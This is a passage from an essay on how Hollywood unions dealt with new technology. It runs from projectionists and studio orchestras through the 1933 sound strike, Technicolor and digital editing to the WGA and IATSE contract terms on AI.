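Later machines weakened the case for keeping the remaining operator. By the 1990s the Regal chain could have theatre managers run its projectors, so a projectionists' strike would not necessarily close a cinema. Digital projection then replaced film in most American cinemas between about 2005 and the mid-2010s. A digital projector plays a computer file, so nobody has to splice or thread film, and one employee can schedule shows on many screens. This eliminated most of the tasks on which the Regal projectionists' court victory had rested, and a contract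 like theirs would have left the union bargaining mainly over the effects of the change.

### Studio orchestras

The AFM did far better with the film studios, which still needed musicians to record scores. Its contracts required each major studio to keep a minimum number of players, and in 1946 Petrillo negotiated a large increase in those minimums. Variety (1946) gives the old minimums and the additions.

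| Studio | Old minimum | 1946 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| MGM, 20th Century-Fox and Warner Bros. | 35 each | 50 each |
| Paramount | 30 | 45 |
| RKO, Columbia, Universal and Republic | 25 each | 36 each |
| Total | 235 | 339 |

Each of these musicians was guaranteed pay for 520 hours a year, an average of ten hours a week. At the new rate of $13.33 an hour, the guarantee came to about $6,900 per player, or $2.35 million for all 339. The previous guarantee had cost about $1.2 million. Petrillo had first asked for 720 musicians at $10,400 each, according to TIME, which would have cost about $7.5 million.

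The 1946 contract also reduced pure standby pay. The union had wanted musicians to be paid every week whether or not they worked. The studios instead got the right to spread the 520 hours over the year, so they could use most of the time they paid for.

The minimum was hard to avoid because the AFM represented nearly all professional musicians in the country and its agreements barred studios from reusing one film's recordings in another. The producers could also afford it, and they considered the 1946 terms a good deal given what Petrillo had first demanded.

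These orchestras ended because the union split, not because a new machine replaced them. In February 1958 the AFM called a strike, and about 300 contract musicians walked out of the major studios. Many Los Angeles players were already furious with Petrillo, chiefly because he had diverted some of their pay into a trust fund for other musicians. In March they formed a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. That July it won the right to represent studio musicians by 580 votes to 484 (Burlingame 1997, *For the Record*).

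The Guild quickly settled the 20-week strike, and its contract replaced the staff orchestras with freelance hiring. Ted Nash, a saxophonist who helped lead the Guild, said this made "a lot of enemies". Freelancing probably hurt the players in most demand the least, while less sought-after musicians lost a guaranteed income. Burlingame's history, published by an association that carried on the Guild's cause, includes little about how those musicians fared.

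The Guild did win a different kind of minimum, which required each filmed television series to hold at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. When the AFM won back the studio musicians in 1960, it raised this to six sessions for every 13 one-hour episodes. In 1955 most filmed series used music recorded abroad, but Burlingame reports that the practice had almost vanished within two years of the Guild's contract. The session rule was only part of the cause, because the Guild had also dropped a costly levy on producers and the success of *Peter Gunn* had made original scores fashionable.

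### Legal limits on standby pay

Congress restricted standby pay in the 1940s, largely in response to the AFM. In the late 1930s the union had persuaded the radio networks and their affiliates to raise their annual spending on staff musicians from $3.5 million to $5.5 million. The Justice Department advised that such agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940. The Lea Act of 1946 then made it an offence to force a broadcaster to employ more people than it needed. Leiter reports that the AFM stopped collecting standby fees from radio and that the number of staff musicians later fell substantially.

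The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 applied a narrower rule to employers in general. It prohibits a union from making an employer pay for services that nobody performs, as Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* notes. The New York local's 1928 proposal, which called for $200 a week with no duty to play, would be hard to defend under that rule. A minimum that gives people actual work is easier to defend, even if the employer would prefer a smaller crew.

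### When a minimum holds

A union's ability to stop the show seems to matter most. Musicians at the Illinois playhouse could stop the show because the stagehands walked out with them, while Chicago's cinema musicians could not. But that ability has to extend to the particular job the rule protects. Projectionists could close a cinema in 1930, but many still lost the second operator because owners knew that one person could by then run the equipment.

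Employers fight a staffing minimum harder when its cost is high compared with their whole budget and with the price of the alternative. The Skouras brothers could easily afford to keep seven idle musicians after dismissing many others, but a small cinema might have spent most of its profit on the same number. Studios accepted 339 musicians partly because a film's score was a small part of its total cost.

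Audiences help a union only if they change what they buy. The Music Defense League collected millions of signatures, but the people who signed apparently kept going to sound films. Audiences help musicians more in live theatre, because people who pay for a Broadway musical generally expect a live performance. Replacing the orchestra with a recording would therefore risk sales as well as a strike. The American Federation of Musicians' *Broadway CBA 2011 2016* (2016) still contained an orchestra minimum, and it allowed a producer to dismiss only the players above that minimum, after ten weeks of a run.

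These cases do not properly separate the three influences, because cinema musicians were at once expensive, easy to do without and unable to sway audiences. The Depression then made owners keener to save money.

### The writers' minimum

The closest modern equivalent is the minimum number of writers on a television series, which the WGA won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios had been hiring smaller groups of writers for shorter periods, and the rule was a response to that more than to software. The minimum rises with the length of the season, from three writers for six episodes or fewer to six writers for 13 or more. A series on which one person writes every episode is exempt.

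The 2023 contract also required some series to employ two writers during filming, besides the showrunner, who is the writer in charge of the series. The 2026 contract keeps these terms and extends the filming requirement. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary, from January 2027 it will cover pay-television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks. The overlap previously exempted these series.

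The writers' staffing minimum looks stronger than the cinema musicians' did. Studios still need scripts, and the 2023 strike showed that writers could interrupt the supply. The staffing minimum also costs studios relatively little. Five writers at the 2023 weekly minimum of $4,362 cost about $22,000 a week, while one episode of a streaming drama often costs several million dollars. The writers also do real work for the money, so the rule should not count as standby pay.

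Audience loyalty is unlikely to help much, because viewers cannot see how many people wrote an episode. The rule also does not control how many series are made. The Writers Guild of America says in its own summary that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs. This happened while the minimum was in force.

One renewal is weak evidence that the minimum will last, because studios have not yet tried to run a large share of their series with only a showrunner and software. If they come to think they can, writers could be in the same position as projectionists in 1930. Studios would still need the showrunner, but they would have a reason to push for smaller writers' rooms when the contract expires in May 2030.

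## Who operates the new equipment

A union that doubts it can keep a machine out can accept the machine on condition that its members operate it. The employer usually gives up little, because somebody has to run the equipment anyway. The union gains jurisdiction over the new work, and with it wages, dues and contributions to its health and pension plans. IATSE took this approach to studio sound in the 1930s and to AI in 2024.

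Unions care which of them gets the work, even if the employer does not. In 1928 several unions claimed the right to run the sound equipment at the Central Theater in New York. The management hired an orchestra for the film rather than settle the dispute, according to a history published by IATSE Local 695, the Hollywood sound technicians' union.

### An agreement that left out sound

The Studio Basic Agreement of November 29, 1926 gave the unions no claim to any particular work. IATSE's *November 29, 1926, the first Studio Basic Agreement is signed* calls it "not so much a contract but a true agreement to negotiate". Under its text, which appears in the House Committee on Education and Labor's hearings, *Jurisdictional disputes in the motion-picture Industry* (1948), five union presidents and five producers would meet regularly to consider disputes over wages, hours and conditions that the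 studios and unions could not settle locally. Any party could withdraw by written notice.

Pat Casey, who handled labour relations for the producers, told the House Committee on Education and Labor that nobody drawing up the agreement had expected talking pictures. *Don Juan* had already come out with its recorded score, but no studio yet had a sound department for unions to argue over. Casey also refused to discuss jurisdiction at the joint meetings, because he thought the unions should settle it among themselves. The studios ran an open shop, meaning they could hire non-union workers. So when sound created a new craft, the agreement included no procedure for deciding who represented it.

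### Local 695 and the strike of 1933

Hollywood had 16 sound channels at the end of 1928 and at least 116 a year later, each with at least a recorder and a mixer. The studios recruited technicians from radio, the telephone business and equipment manufacturers. IATSE put them in Local 37, a large local for many kinds of studio mechanic. In September 1930 a group of them applied for their own charter, and IATSE installed them as Local 695 about two weeks later.

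At the ceremony J. W. Gillette of the musicians' union said that 2,000 of its 4,000 members were out of work. He urged the new local to think about "the control of machines" and warned that machines would replace half the men in the room unless labour dealt with the problem within two years.

The more immediate threat came from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). Its members ran the studios' powerhouses and generators and had installed much of the sound equipment. Smith reports in *Beginnings of Local 695, Part 2* that the American Federation of Labor, to which both unions belonged, had granted the IBEW jurisdiction over studio sound before Local 695 existed.

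By 1933 Local 695 had contracts with some independent producers, but most of the major studios refused to sign. Columbia argued that it already belonged to the Basic Agreement and should not face a strike. The local regarded this as stalling, since the agreement covered four other IATSE locals but not Local 695. Casey, speaking for the producers, called the matter a dispute between two unions. The local gave the majors until midnight on Saturday, July 22, and then went on strike.

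Press' *Hollywood Strike* (1933) reported that 665 sound technicians walked out, and that 5,000 other technicians followed after the studios hired non-union replacements. The carpenters, the musicians and the IBEW's electricians kept working. Studios advertised in newspapers and on the radio for men with broadcasting or telephone experience, and had filled more than 300 positions by Monday evening. Paramount rehearsed without sound while it trained its recruits, and MGM admitted it did not know how its new crews' recordings would sound.

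An IBEW vice president then threatened to pull all his members out of the studios if the producers negotiated with Local 695. The studios could put up with bad sound for a few weeks but could not film without electricity. At management's request, carpenters also took on work that IATSE members had done, as the carpenters' president, William Hutcheson, later told the House Committee on Education and Labor.

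IATSE lost thousands of members within a month. Local 37 had about 3,000 before the strike and a few hundred afterwards. By early 1934 the IBEW had contracts for sound work at many studios, at much lower wages than Local 695 had asked for. According to Smith, some studio representatives privately estimated that the strike cost $2 million in lost production.

Casey insisted that jurisdiction, not wages or hours, had caused the strike. His memory was unreliable on at least one point. He said there had been no picket lines, but Smith describes one at RKO. Smith, who was writing for Local 695's magazine, is more sympathetic to the strikers. Their accounts of the cause are still compatible, because the local wanted a contract on wages and conditions, and the IBEW's jurisdictional claim gave the studios a reason to refuse.

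### How IATSE got the work back

IATSE recovered because its projectionists could close the studios' cinemas. In 1934 George Browne became IATSE's president with the backing of the Chicago mob. He and his assistant Willie Bioff threatened to disrupt the cinemas, and a short strike by projectionists in Chicago had already shown how expensive that would be. *Motion-Picture Jurisdictional Disputes* contains the agreement that readmitted IATSE to the Basic Agreement as of December 9, 1935. On January 2, 1936 the studios began a closed shop, in which only union members could do the work, and at least 4,000 people returned to IATSE.

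Smith's *Beginnings of Local 695 Part 3* reports that Bioff then demanded $2 million from the industry and settled for $50,000 a year from each major studio and $25,000 from each smaller one. A federal court convicted him and Browne of extortion in 1941. The recovery is therefore a poor example of ordinary bargaining, because the studios may have been paying for protection as well as labour peace.

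The projectionists did have power over the studios, though, and the sound technicians knew they depended on it. In 1939 Local 695 voted to let IATSE's national leaders bargain for it, because members thought a projectionists' walkout was the only threat the studios took seriously. That April the producers agreed to negotiate only after IATSE threatened such a walkout.

### Dividing the sound work

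IATSE and the IBEW agreed on a division of sound work in 1936, but the agreement did not end the dispute. Harold Smith, Local 695's business representative, said he had not been a party to it. According to *Motion-Picture Jurisdictional Disputes*, the IBEW's Local 40 complained in 1944 that IATSE members were making sound cables at RKO. The studio stopped the job and eventually gave the work to "two-card men", who belonged to both unions.

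A later written agreement, which *Motion-Picture Jurisdictional Disputes* reproduces, assigned those cables to the IBEW. The IBEW's Local 40 also got the installation of permanent recording equipment, the manufacture of electrical sound equipment and most work on generators. A Local 695 engineer could still service his own sound truck and portable equipment on location. Each union gave up its claim to the work on the other's list. Workers whose jobs now fell to the other union kept those jobs and transferred to that union for a fee of $102 or $125. Richard Walsh, Browne's successor, told the hearings that the agreement settled a dispute dating from 1933.

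The sound technicians' case is good evidence that jurisdiction affects pay, because competition between the unions let the studios sign with the cheaper one. The case is weak evidence that jurisdiction protects jobs, since a sound department needed a similar number of people whichever union they belonged to. Sound recording was also new work, so these crews had not replaced an older group of IATSE members.

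### The AI terms of 2024

IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024*, which covers the West Coast studio crafts, applies the same principle to AI. A producer may require employees to use any AI system, but those employees stay under the union contract while they write prompts or otherwise oversee the system.

The clause covers employees whom the producer assigns to AI work, but it does not oblige the producer to assign that work to them. Another paragraph says that nothing in the article changes the scope of the existing contracts. If a director makes a shot with generative video, IATSE would have to show that the work already belonged to one of its crafts. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's note on the deal, *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), therefore overstates the terms when it says they ensure that humans will perform AI-related tasks.

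Employees can refuse very little. They can ask to discuss a requirement to use AI if the production schedule allows time, but the producer decides. They can refuse a scan of their face or voice. The producer also cannot require them to supply prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee".

That last protection could be hard to enforce. If a producer dismisses two illustrators after a colleague starts generating their drawings, the union has a clear complaint. But if the producer hired five illustrators for the last film and hires three for the next, it may be impossible to tell whom the software displaced. The second situation is likely to be much more common, because film crews are usually hired for one production at a time.

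The contract also lets an arbitrator award money or other remedies, but not prohibit or restrict an AI system. An attached letter recognises the producer's right to use AI and its duty to negotiate over the effects on employees when the union asks. IATSE thus kept the right to bargain over the effects of AI but largely gave up bargaining over the decision to use it. IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024), which went to members before the vote, said that the contract would cover assigned AI work. It did not mention the producer's right to require the use of any AI system, or the limit on arbitrators.

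The parties call training their preferred way of dealing with the effects of new technology. They promised a joint committee that would meet within 90 days of ratification and design courses in the AI tools used in a member's present job or the skills needed to move to another. The contract does not guarantee a job after a course. The signed text mentions funding only in a bracketed note that the parties discussed a mechanism.

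The attached letter extends an older "Technological Change" clause to every West Coast studio local when the change involves AI. The version in the videotape agreement published by the AMPTP gives producers an "unrestricted right" to adopt new equipment, but they must give 30 days' notice and try to retrain a permanently displaced worker who qualifies for an available job. Otherwise they owe displacement pay, from one week's pay for someone with one or two qualifying years to ten weeks' for someone with 20 or more.

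Freelancers may find it hard to collect. A worker needs at least one qualifying year with the producer concerned, which the 2024 deal reduced from 200 days to 170. Someone who worked 60 days for each of three studios would have no qualifying year with any of them. The clause also exempts temporary experiments, so a studio could test a system on a real production without giving notice.

### The argument inside the union

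IATSE's leaders argued that members could keep AI work only by becoming good at it. The union's president, Matthew Loeb, told members that the way to keep their jurisdiction was to "make ourselves the experts", according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by Artdaily. Cathy Repola, who led the editors' local, said of AI that "we cannot defy it or attempt to prohibit its use", and that productions would leave the country if every IATSE member refused to use it. The leaders also pointed out that their contract covered dozens of crafts, which made a general ban harder to write than the one the writers had won.

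The history of sound gives Repola some support. In 1933 the studios replaced a large part of a skilled workforce in one weekday, in the same city. Today many workers know how to use a computer, and a studio can send work to other countries far more easily than in 1933. But Repola was defending a deal she wanted members to approve, and nobody had tested whether studios would leave over AI.

The critics replied that members could keep all the work and still lose many of the jobs. Thomas Moore, a television editor, told the newspaper that software able to assemble a first cut could eliminate a third of editors' workdays. He usually shared a season with two other editors, and on his estimate two people could do the work of all three. Both could still be IATSE members on full union pay. Christopher Glass, a production designer, objected to the clause that lets studios require the use of AI. The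 writers' contract has no such clause, and the writers had also won a general staffing minimum, which IATSE had not.

More than 85% of the vote favoured the contract. The result doesn't reliably show what members thought of the AI terms, because they were also voting on wages, pensions and safety rules, and a rejection might have led to a strike while work was scarce. The Animation Guild, an IATSE local that bargains separately, had hoped for better AI terms. One of its board members worried that the parent union's deal would make them harder to get, since studios tend to offer one union what another has already accepted.

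IATSE has continued to prepare its members to work with AI. In October 2026, IATSE (2026) appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Arnold is a former president of Local 695 and chaired the union's AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026). She wants crew members to help create the tools. On December 4, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI affects entertainment workers. Both steps should better inform the union's next negotiations, but neither changes what a producer may do under the present contract.

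### When one operator replaces several crafts

Suppose a scene would take six people from six crafts ten days each, and one person using generative video could make it in ten days. IATSE's members would go from 60 days of work to 10 if the union had jurisdiction over the software, and to none if it did not. The union would have good reason to fight for those ten days, but they would be only a sixth of the original work. To keep members' total pay the same, studios would have to produce six times as many such scenes or pay the operator six times as much.

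The technological change clause lets either side ask for a new pay rate when equipment substantially changes a job, and an arbitrator can decide the rate if the two sides cannot agree. An AI operator might get a raise this way, but a sixfold increase is very unlikely. The union's health plan would also lose income, because producers pay into it partly by the hour.

The locals would then have to decide which of them the operator belonged to. The Basic Agreement lists 14 West Coast locals, including separate ones for art directors, costume designers, lighting technicians and camera crews. It places AI work under the "applicable" contract, but a single prompt can produce a set, costumes, lighting and a camera movement. In the 1940s, IATSE locals at RKO disagreed over who should operate electric fans, according to *Motion-Picture Jurisdictional Disputes*. The stakes would be higher with generative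 video, because the losing locals might have little other work on the scene.

The operator's bargaining power would depend on how hard the job is to learn. A projectionist could stop a show in 1930, but Local 695's members could not stop the studios in 1933, because radio and telephone technicians knew enough to do their jobs. If generative video takes years to use well, IATSE's training could make its members hard to replace. If an assistant can learn it in a week, jurisdiction will depend on the contract and on other crafts' willingness to strike.

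Jurisdiction protects more jobs when the contract also sets how many people must do the work. IATSE Local 695's *IATSE Negotiations Contract Ratification* reports that the sound technicians won "critical staffing protections" for the sound and video departments in their own 2024 agreement. The Basic Agreement's AI article doesn't set a minimum number of people for any task, and the crafts' next chance to add one will probably come when the agreement expires on July 31, 2027.

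## Crafts that survived with different tasks: colour and digital editing

Colour film and computer editing changed the work of cinematographers and editors without abolishing either job. Most of the people who lost work were in lower-status jobs, such as laboratory technicians, negative cutters and assistant editors. Unions often won jurisdiction over the new tasks, but jurisdiction did little to determine how many assistants an editor would have or how beginners would learn the craft.

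### Technicolor's package

From 1932, a studio that wanted to film in full colour had to deal with Technicolor, which owned the three-strip cameras and never sold them. According to TIME, the company "sold a service", insisted that its own crews operate the equipment and took the cameras back to its laboratory every night.

Studios that rented a Technicolor camera also got a Technicolor cameraman, who worked alongside their own cinematographer. They also paid for a colour consultant to advise on sets and costumes, and Technicolor's laboratory developed the negatives and made the prints for cinemas. The consultants formed a Color Advisory Department, which Radiolab (2012) considers the most crucial part of the package. Its head was Natalie Kalmus, the ex-wife of Technicolor's founder, Herbert Kalmus. Lewis (2021) explains in *Natalie Kalmus* that studios had to hire her if they wanted the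 process. Time's *Whitney Colors* reports that she had started by showing inexperienced producers how to use the rented cameras.

In the mid-1930s the business magazine Fortune calculated what a studio would pay Technicolor. A camera rented for $90 a week, and a part-time colour director cost $125 a week. For a feature with 200 cinema prints, Technicolor's photographic charges came to $125,200, compared with about $40,000 for black and white. The prints accounted for $88,000 of Technicolor's total, or 70%. Renting out two cameras for an eight-week shoot would have brought in only $1,440, so the cameras were probably worth far more to the company for the print orders they helped secure than for the rent.

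The arrangement took some authority away from studio cinematographers and designers. Colour film needed a lot of light, which affected how an art director could paint a set. Business Screen (1938) advised art directors to darken part of a set by keeping light off it rather than painting it dark, because a dark-painted set might later need strong lighting. By the early 1940s Technicolor's consultants were planning the colours of a whole film in advance. Some film-makers resented Kalmus's advice and occasionally sent her away from the set.

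Technicolor's stated policy was to keep a small core of camera and colour staff and invite the studios' own people to work with them. Herbert Kalmus recalled in *Technicolor Adventures in Cinemaland* (1938) that he had wanted to make short films partly to prove that black-and-white cameramen could easily learn to light for colour. Producers already had their own colour experts by the mid-1930s, according to American WideScreen Museum's *Around the Work of These Seven Revolves the Current Renaissance*, which reproduces part of the Fortune article. A writer in American Cinematographer (1941) predicted that the future of colour lay "in the hands of the cinematographers". Studio staff were thus learning the consultants' work well before the studios could do without Technicolor's cameras.

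In 1938 Kalmus expected the three-strip camera to become unnecessary within two years, but that took more than a decade. Once studios could use Kodak's 1950 negative in their own cameras, they no longer had to accept Technicolor's cameramen and consultants. By the mid-1950s studios had stopped using the three-strip camera.

Antitrust law may also have weakened Technicolor's hold on colour filming. The Department of Justice sued Technicolor and Kodak in August 1947 over their control of professional colour filming, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Final Judgement Against Defendants Technicolor, Inc. and Technicolor Motion Picture Corporation* (1950) ended the case against Technicolor in February 1950. The new film stock probably mattered more, because it removed the need for the special camera. Technicolor went on making prints, which had always been the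 larger part of its business.

### Why colour caused so little conflict

The record of labour disputes over colour is very thin. It contains complaints about Technicolor's consultants, but no well-known strike or contract fight comparable to the sound technicians' walkout of 1933.

Film crews had less reason to fight colour. A colour production needed everyone a black-and-white production did, plus Technicolor's staff. The change was also slow. American WideScreen Museum's *Technicolor's Camera*, another page of the Fortune article, counts only nine three-colour cameras in the world. Each took five months to build and cost about $15,000, compared with $3,500 for a black-and-white camera. If each production used two, studios could make only four colour films at a time.

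People may have objected without a dispute being recorded. Union contracts dealt mainly with wages, hours and jurisdiction, so an argument over who chose the colour of a dress might never have reached a union official. Still, colour shows that control over a film's appearance can move from one group to another without any bargaining. The lack of bargaining over colour also leaves less evidence for predicting contract terms, because only three of the four earlier technologies produced much bargaining.

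### From colour timing to digital grading

A film's colours have to stay consistent from one shot to the next. In the laboratory, this was the job of the colour timer, who adjusted how much red, green and blue light the printing machine shone through the negative. The timer could make a whole shot warmer or darker but could not easily change one part of the picture. StudioDaily (2003) reported that final timing usually took a weekend or two and that cinematographers worked with the same timers on film after film.

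Digital grading replaced the printer's lights with a computer. A scanner turns the negative into digital files, a colourist adjusts them and a recorder puts the result back on film, a process film-makers call a digital intermediate. The colourist can darken the sky or brighten a single face. Gary Ross used the process on *Pleasantville* in 1998, and Roger Deakins used it to tone down the green foliage in *O Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2000). Another 20 to 25 American features had used it by 2003.

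Some cinematographers saw the colourist as a possible rival. John Lindley, who shot *Pleasantville*, said there was "a new player in town" who could change the contrast and brightness that cinematographers normally controlled. Technicolor's consultants had once held a similar position. John Schwartzman, who shot *Seabiscuit*, by contrast felt more involved than he had at a film laboratory, because he could ask for small changes and see them immediately. He considered his colourist "a film timer who happens to work with computers".

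Cinematographers could guide the colourist only if they were present. Studios had not traditionally paid them for colour timing, and many would already be shooting their next film. The work used to take a weekend or two, or 20 to 40 hours at ten hours a day. For *Open Range*, J. Michael Muro had a budget of about 100 hours in the digital suite. If studios had still not paid for this work, cinematographers would have had to put in two and a half to five times as many unpaid hours to keep control of the image. Their authority therefore depended partly on whether studios would pay for their time.

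Laboratory workers lost jobs as well as authority. IATSE's contracts at the Deluxe and Technicolor laboratories covered more than 900 people when Thomas Short led the union, according to its *Deluxe and Technicolor Film Lab Workers Ratify Three-Year Contracts*. Those jobs depended mainly on making thousands of prints for cinemas. Cinemas worldwide used about 13 billion feet of film in 2008, and one analyst expected them to use 4 billion in 2012, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Digital Prints All Over Lab Layoffs*.

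In late 2010 Technicolor expected to cut 100 or more jobs when it closed a plant, and said the number depended on talks with the unions (Los Angeles Times, 2010). The following January, 394 people lost their jobs in what appears to be the same closure. Technicolor laid off about 500 laboratory workers in Los Angeles within a year, although it rehired about 100 of them at a new plant for large-format film. The unions could bargain over the closures but had no way to restore demand for film prints.

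Technicians now prepare films for cinemas as digital packages instead of prints. Those at Deluxe Technicolor Digital Cinema complained of stagnant wages and trouble paying their rent. CineMontage (2017), the editors' union magazine, noted that the old laboratories had each employed hundreds of people in comparable jobs. The digital technicians eventually joined the union, and CineMontage reported that 89% of those voting approved their first contract. The contract moved them into the industry's shared health and pension plans. The union regained this work only after most of the laboratory jobs had gone.

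### Cutting film by hand

Until about 1990, feature film editors normally worked with a workprint, a physical copy that the laboratory made from each day's negative. Assistants lined it up with the separately recorded sound and entered code numbers in a book so that anyone could find a particular piece of film.

The editor watched each shot on a viewing machine, marked a frame, cut the film there and joined it to the next shot with tape. Assistants filed the unused pieces, called trims, and retrieved them if the editor needed them to change the scene. Comparing two versions was slow because there was usually only one workprint, so the editor had to take the first version apart to build the second.

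After the director and studio approved the cut, a negative cutter matched the original negative to the workprint. The negative had numbers along its edge, but when these repeated, the cutter had to compare the images by eye. An ordinary reel had about 300 cuts, and a mistake could ruin irreplaceable film. The laboratory made the cinema prints from the finished negative.

### Cutting on a computer

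With an Avid system, assistants copied the footage into the computer and labelled it. The editor then chose where each shot should begin and end. The computer stored these choices as a list of instructions and left the footage unchanged, so no one had to splice film or file trims, and an editor could keep many versions of a scene.

At first many productions involved both film and digital work. Dede Allen, who had edited *Bonnie and Clyde*, first used an Avid on *Wonder Boys* (2000). Interviewed by Goldman in *Dede on Digital*, she described separate assistant jobs for the film and the computer, and thought one person would find it extremely difficult to do both. While movies were still released to cinemas on film, somebody had to handle the physical material as well as the digital copy.

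Editors could learn the new system without giving up the skills that made them valuable. In November 1990, a panel that included Avid and rival manufacturers agreed that some editors might face "a large learning curve", according to a report by SMPTE, the film and television engineers' society. Allen could not type when she began but learned to use the Avid. She thought storytelling, judging performances and good taste still made someone a good editor. That helps explain why experienced editors did not lose their work to people who only knew computers.

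Computers made each cut faster but did not necessarily shorten the job. *The Impact of Nonlinear Editing on the Post-Production Process* reports an experiment at Baylor University in which students who used computer systems spent more time on their projects than those who used older videotape systems. The computer users' projects were better and had fewer mistakes, and their approach was more sophisticated. The students were not working to a studio's schedule, and the comparison was with tape rather than film, but the experiment is still useful evidence that people may spend the time they save on trying more ideas.

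Professional editors had less choice. Allen said directors had come to expect quick changes because the cutting itself was faster. A director might ask for six versions of a scene and tell the editor not to worry about the sound, and the editor would then be up all night fixing it. She also found studios more willing to bring in a second editor to rework a film, though they had done so before computers. She acknowledged that her evidence on digital cutting rooms came mainly from one film.

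### Fewer assistants and more versions

Assistants took on much of the extra work. Sara Mineo, who worked on *The Walking Dead*, told Kaufman in *A Balancing Act* that she could spend hours adding horses' footsteps to scenes shot without sound. The effects were temporary, but people no longer wanted to watch a cut without them. She also made separate versions of each episode for the sound, music and visual effects departments. Two years earlier, she had made one tape and sent it to an outside company to copy.

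By the early 2010s, about 20 years after Avid's first system, some editing rooms were also doing temporary sound mixes, colour correction and the final assembly of high-quality footage. Much of this work had gone to outside companies, often without union contracts. The union gained jurisdiction over it, but its assistants were already short of time. Marty Heselov, who represented assistants on the union's board, said they would rather have the work than lose it.

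The number of assistants appears to have fallen. John Vitale, another board member, remembered four or five assistants preparing the daily footage in the film era. Mineo described television shows on which two assistants served three editors. These recollections come from different kinds of production, so they don't show how many jobs disappeared. But about a decade earlier John Axelrad, an editor who had been an assistant, told Cohen in *Editors & Assistants* that a typical cutting room probably had fewer assistants than before.

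Producers sometimes treated faster equipment as a reason to hire fewer people. Jouvens Exantus, an assistant in reality television, said that a newer system had halved the time needed to load footage. Producers concluded that they needed one fewer assistant, although the system had created other problems that somebody had to solve.

The price of equipment further separated assistants from editors. Film cutting equipment was cheap enough for everyone to have a workstation and keep similar hours, but Avid systems were expensive, so assistants often had to use them when the editor was not there. Union pay rules added to this separation. In Los Angeles, editors worked 12 hours a day before earning overtime, while assistants had a 45-hour weekly guarantee. An assistant who kept an editor's hours for five days would work 60 hours, 15 beyond the guarantee.

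Some assistants worked those hours without pay because they feared they would lose their next job if they complained. The union called this a breach of contract and a violation of state law, but it relied on members to report it. Editors and assistants in New York both earned overtime after 40 hours, and Cohen found fewer problems there. The effects of the same machine could therefore vary with the contract terms.

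### How assistants learned to edit

Promotion had been slow but fairly predictable in the studio era. Rudy Freeman, a longtime assistant at 20th Century Fox, recalls in CineMontage's *Longtime Assistants* that people spent up to four years as apprentices and about another four as assistants before anyone considered them for an editor's job.

Much of the teaching happened because the editor needed somebody nearby. Allen used to call in an apprentice to hold her trims, and the apprentice could watch her work. Handing over film also gave assistants a chance to guess what the editor would do next. By the mid-1990s, the only sounds Sawhill heard when visiting the cutting room for Ron Howard's *Ransom* were the actors' voices and the clicking of a keyboard (*Electronic Film Editing*).

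Once computers made the apprentice's task unnecessary, editors had to set aside time to teach. The editor Paul Dixon told Cohen that schedules left little time for this. Assistants could now practise on a digital copy without damaging anything, but often did so alone. Some editors still gave them scenes to cut and discussed the results. On other productions, assistants cut trailers or recaps instead, which Vitale saw mainly as a way for studios to avoid paying an editor.

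Digital editing had advantages for teaching too. Peter Frank, a New York editor, thought that an assistant could learn more by watching someone use an Avid, because decisions came faster and the reasoning behind them was easier to see. StudioDaily's *Veterans and Assistants on How to Get Ahead in Editing* (2005) reported that assistants were by then often teaching editors about the technology. The main problem was therefore access, because assistants who spent all day preparing files in another room could not watch the editor.

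The problem lasted long after the transition. Two longtime staff members at the editors' union told CineMontage (2018) that there were fewer ways to learn editing through apprenticeship. One said that members "long for mentoring".

### The last negative cutters

Negative cutters survived the first stage of digital editing because a film edited on a computer could still need a finished negative. In 2003 Mo Henry, who owned a negative cutting company, had credits on 23 features, according to Sports Video Group's *Preparing for Act III* (2004). Those credits show how busy the leading company was, but not that the whole trade was healthy.

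Digital finishing made it unnecessary to cut the negative, and films shot on digital cameras had no negative at all. Around 2005 Henry told the employees of her negative-cutting company to look for other jobs. She was still in business in 2015, with three union negative cutters. In *Mo Henry*, she told Kaufman she believed hers was by then the last union company of its kind. Some directors still wanted to shoot on film, and studios paid the company to organise old footage for their archives.

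Negative cutting usually cost $10,000 to $15,000 a film, although Henry charged $100,000 for *The Matrix*. Those sums were small compared with a studio feature's budget, so cheaper labour would probably not have saved the craft. Henry correctly forecast what would happen but got the timing wrong. Anyone who waited for negative cutters to disappear before judging the effects of digital editing would have waited more than 20 years.

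### What the editors' union did

The Editors Guild, IATSE's local for film editors, began preparing for electronic editing before the Avid appeared. Ron Kutak joined its staff in 1981 to organise videotape workers and started a training programme with support from the state of California. He ran the union from 1984 to 2016. Landler reports in a profile for the union's magazine that Kutak wanted members to help test new methods and teach them to others.

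Kutak also wanted more people to qualify for union jobs. Entry depended on a roster, an approved list of experienced workers, which could be very hard to get on without a union job. Other contract provisions prevented younger members from becoming editors. In 1989 the union changed the roster rules to admit all qualified editing employees. The change came just as computers were beginning to undermine the informal training that had turned assistants into editors.

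The union then brought related jobs together. It took in post-production sound workers from Local 695, and in 1998 its Los Angeles and New York locals merged into a national one, Local 700. Re-recording mixers from New York and story analysts also joined. The laboratory technicians of Local 683, including negative cutters, followed in 2010. A task could now move between these crafts without leaving the union. In 2019 the union won a vote at Pinewood Atlanta to represent a group that included laboratory operators and colourists, although the NLRB's *Pinewood Atlanta, LLC* (2019) lists only two eligible voters.

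The original editors' society had 571 members in 1937, according to the Motion Picture Editors Guild's *A Brief History of The Editors Guild, IATSE Local 700*. Burman and Catoline's *Editors and Industry Leaders Laud MPEG Chief Kutak at Retirement Gala* reported that active membership rose from under 3,000 to more than 7,500 during Kutak's leadership. The mergers and easier entry account for an unknown part of this increase, so the figures cannot show whether digital editing created more jobs than it eliminated.

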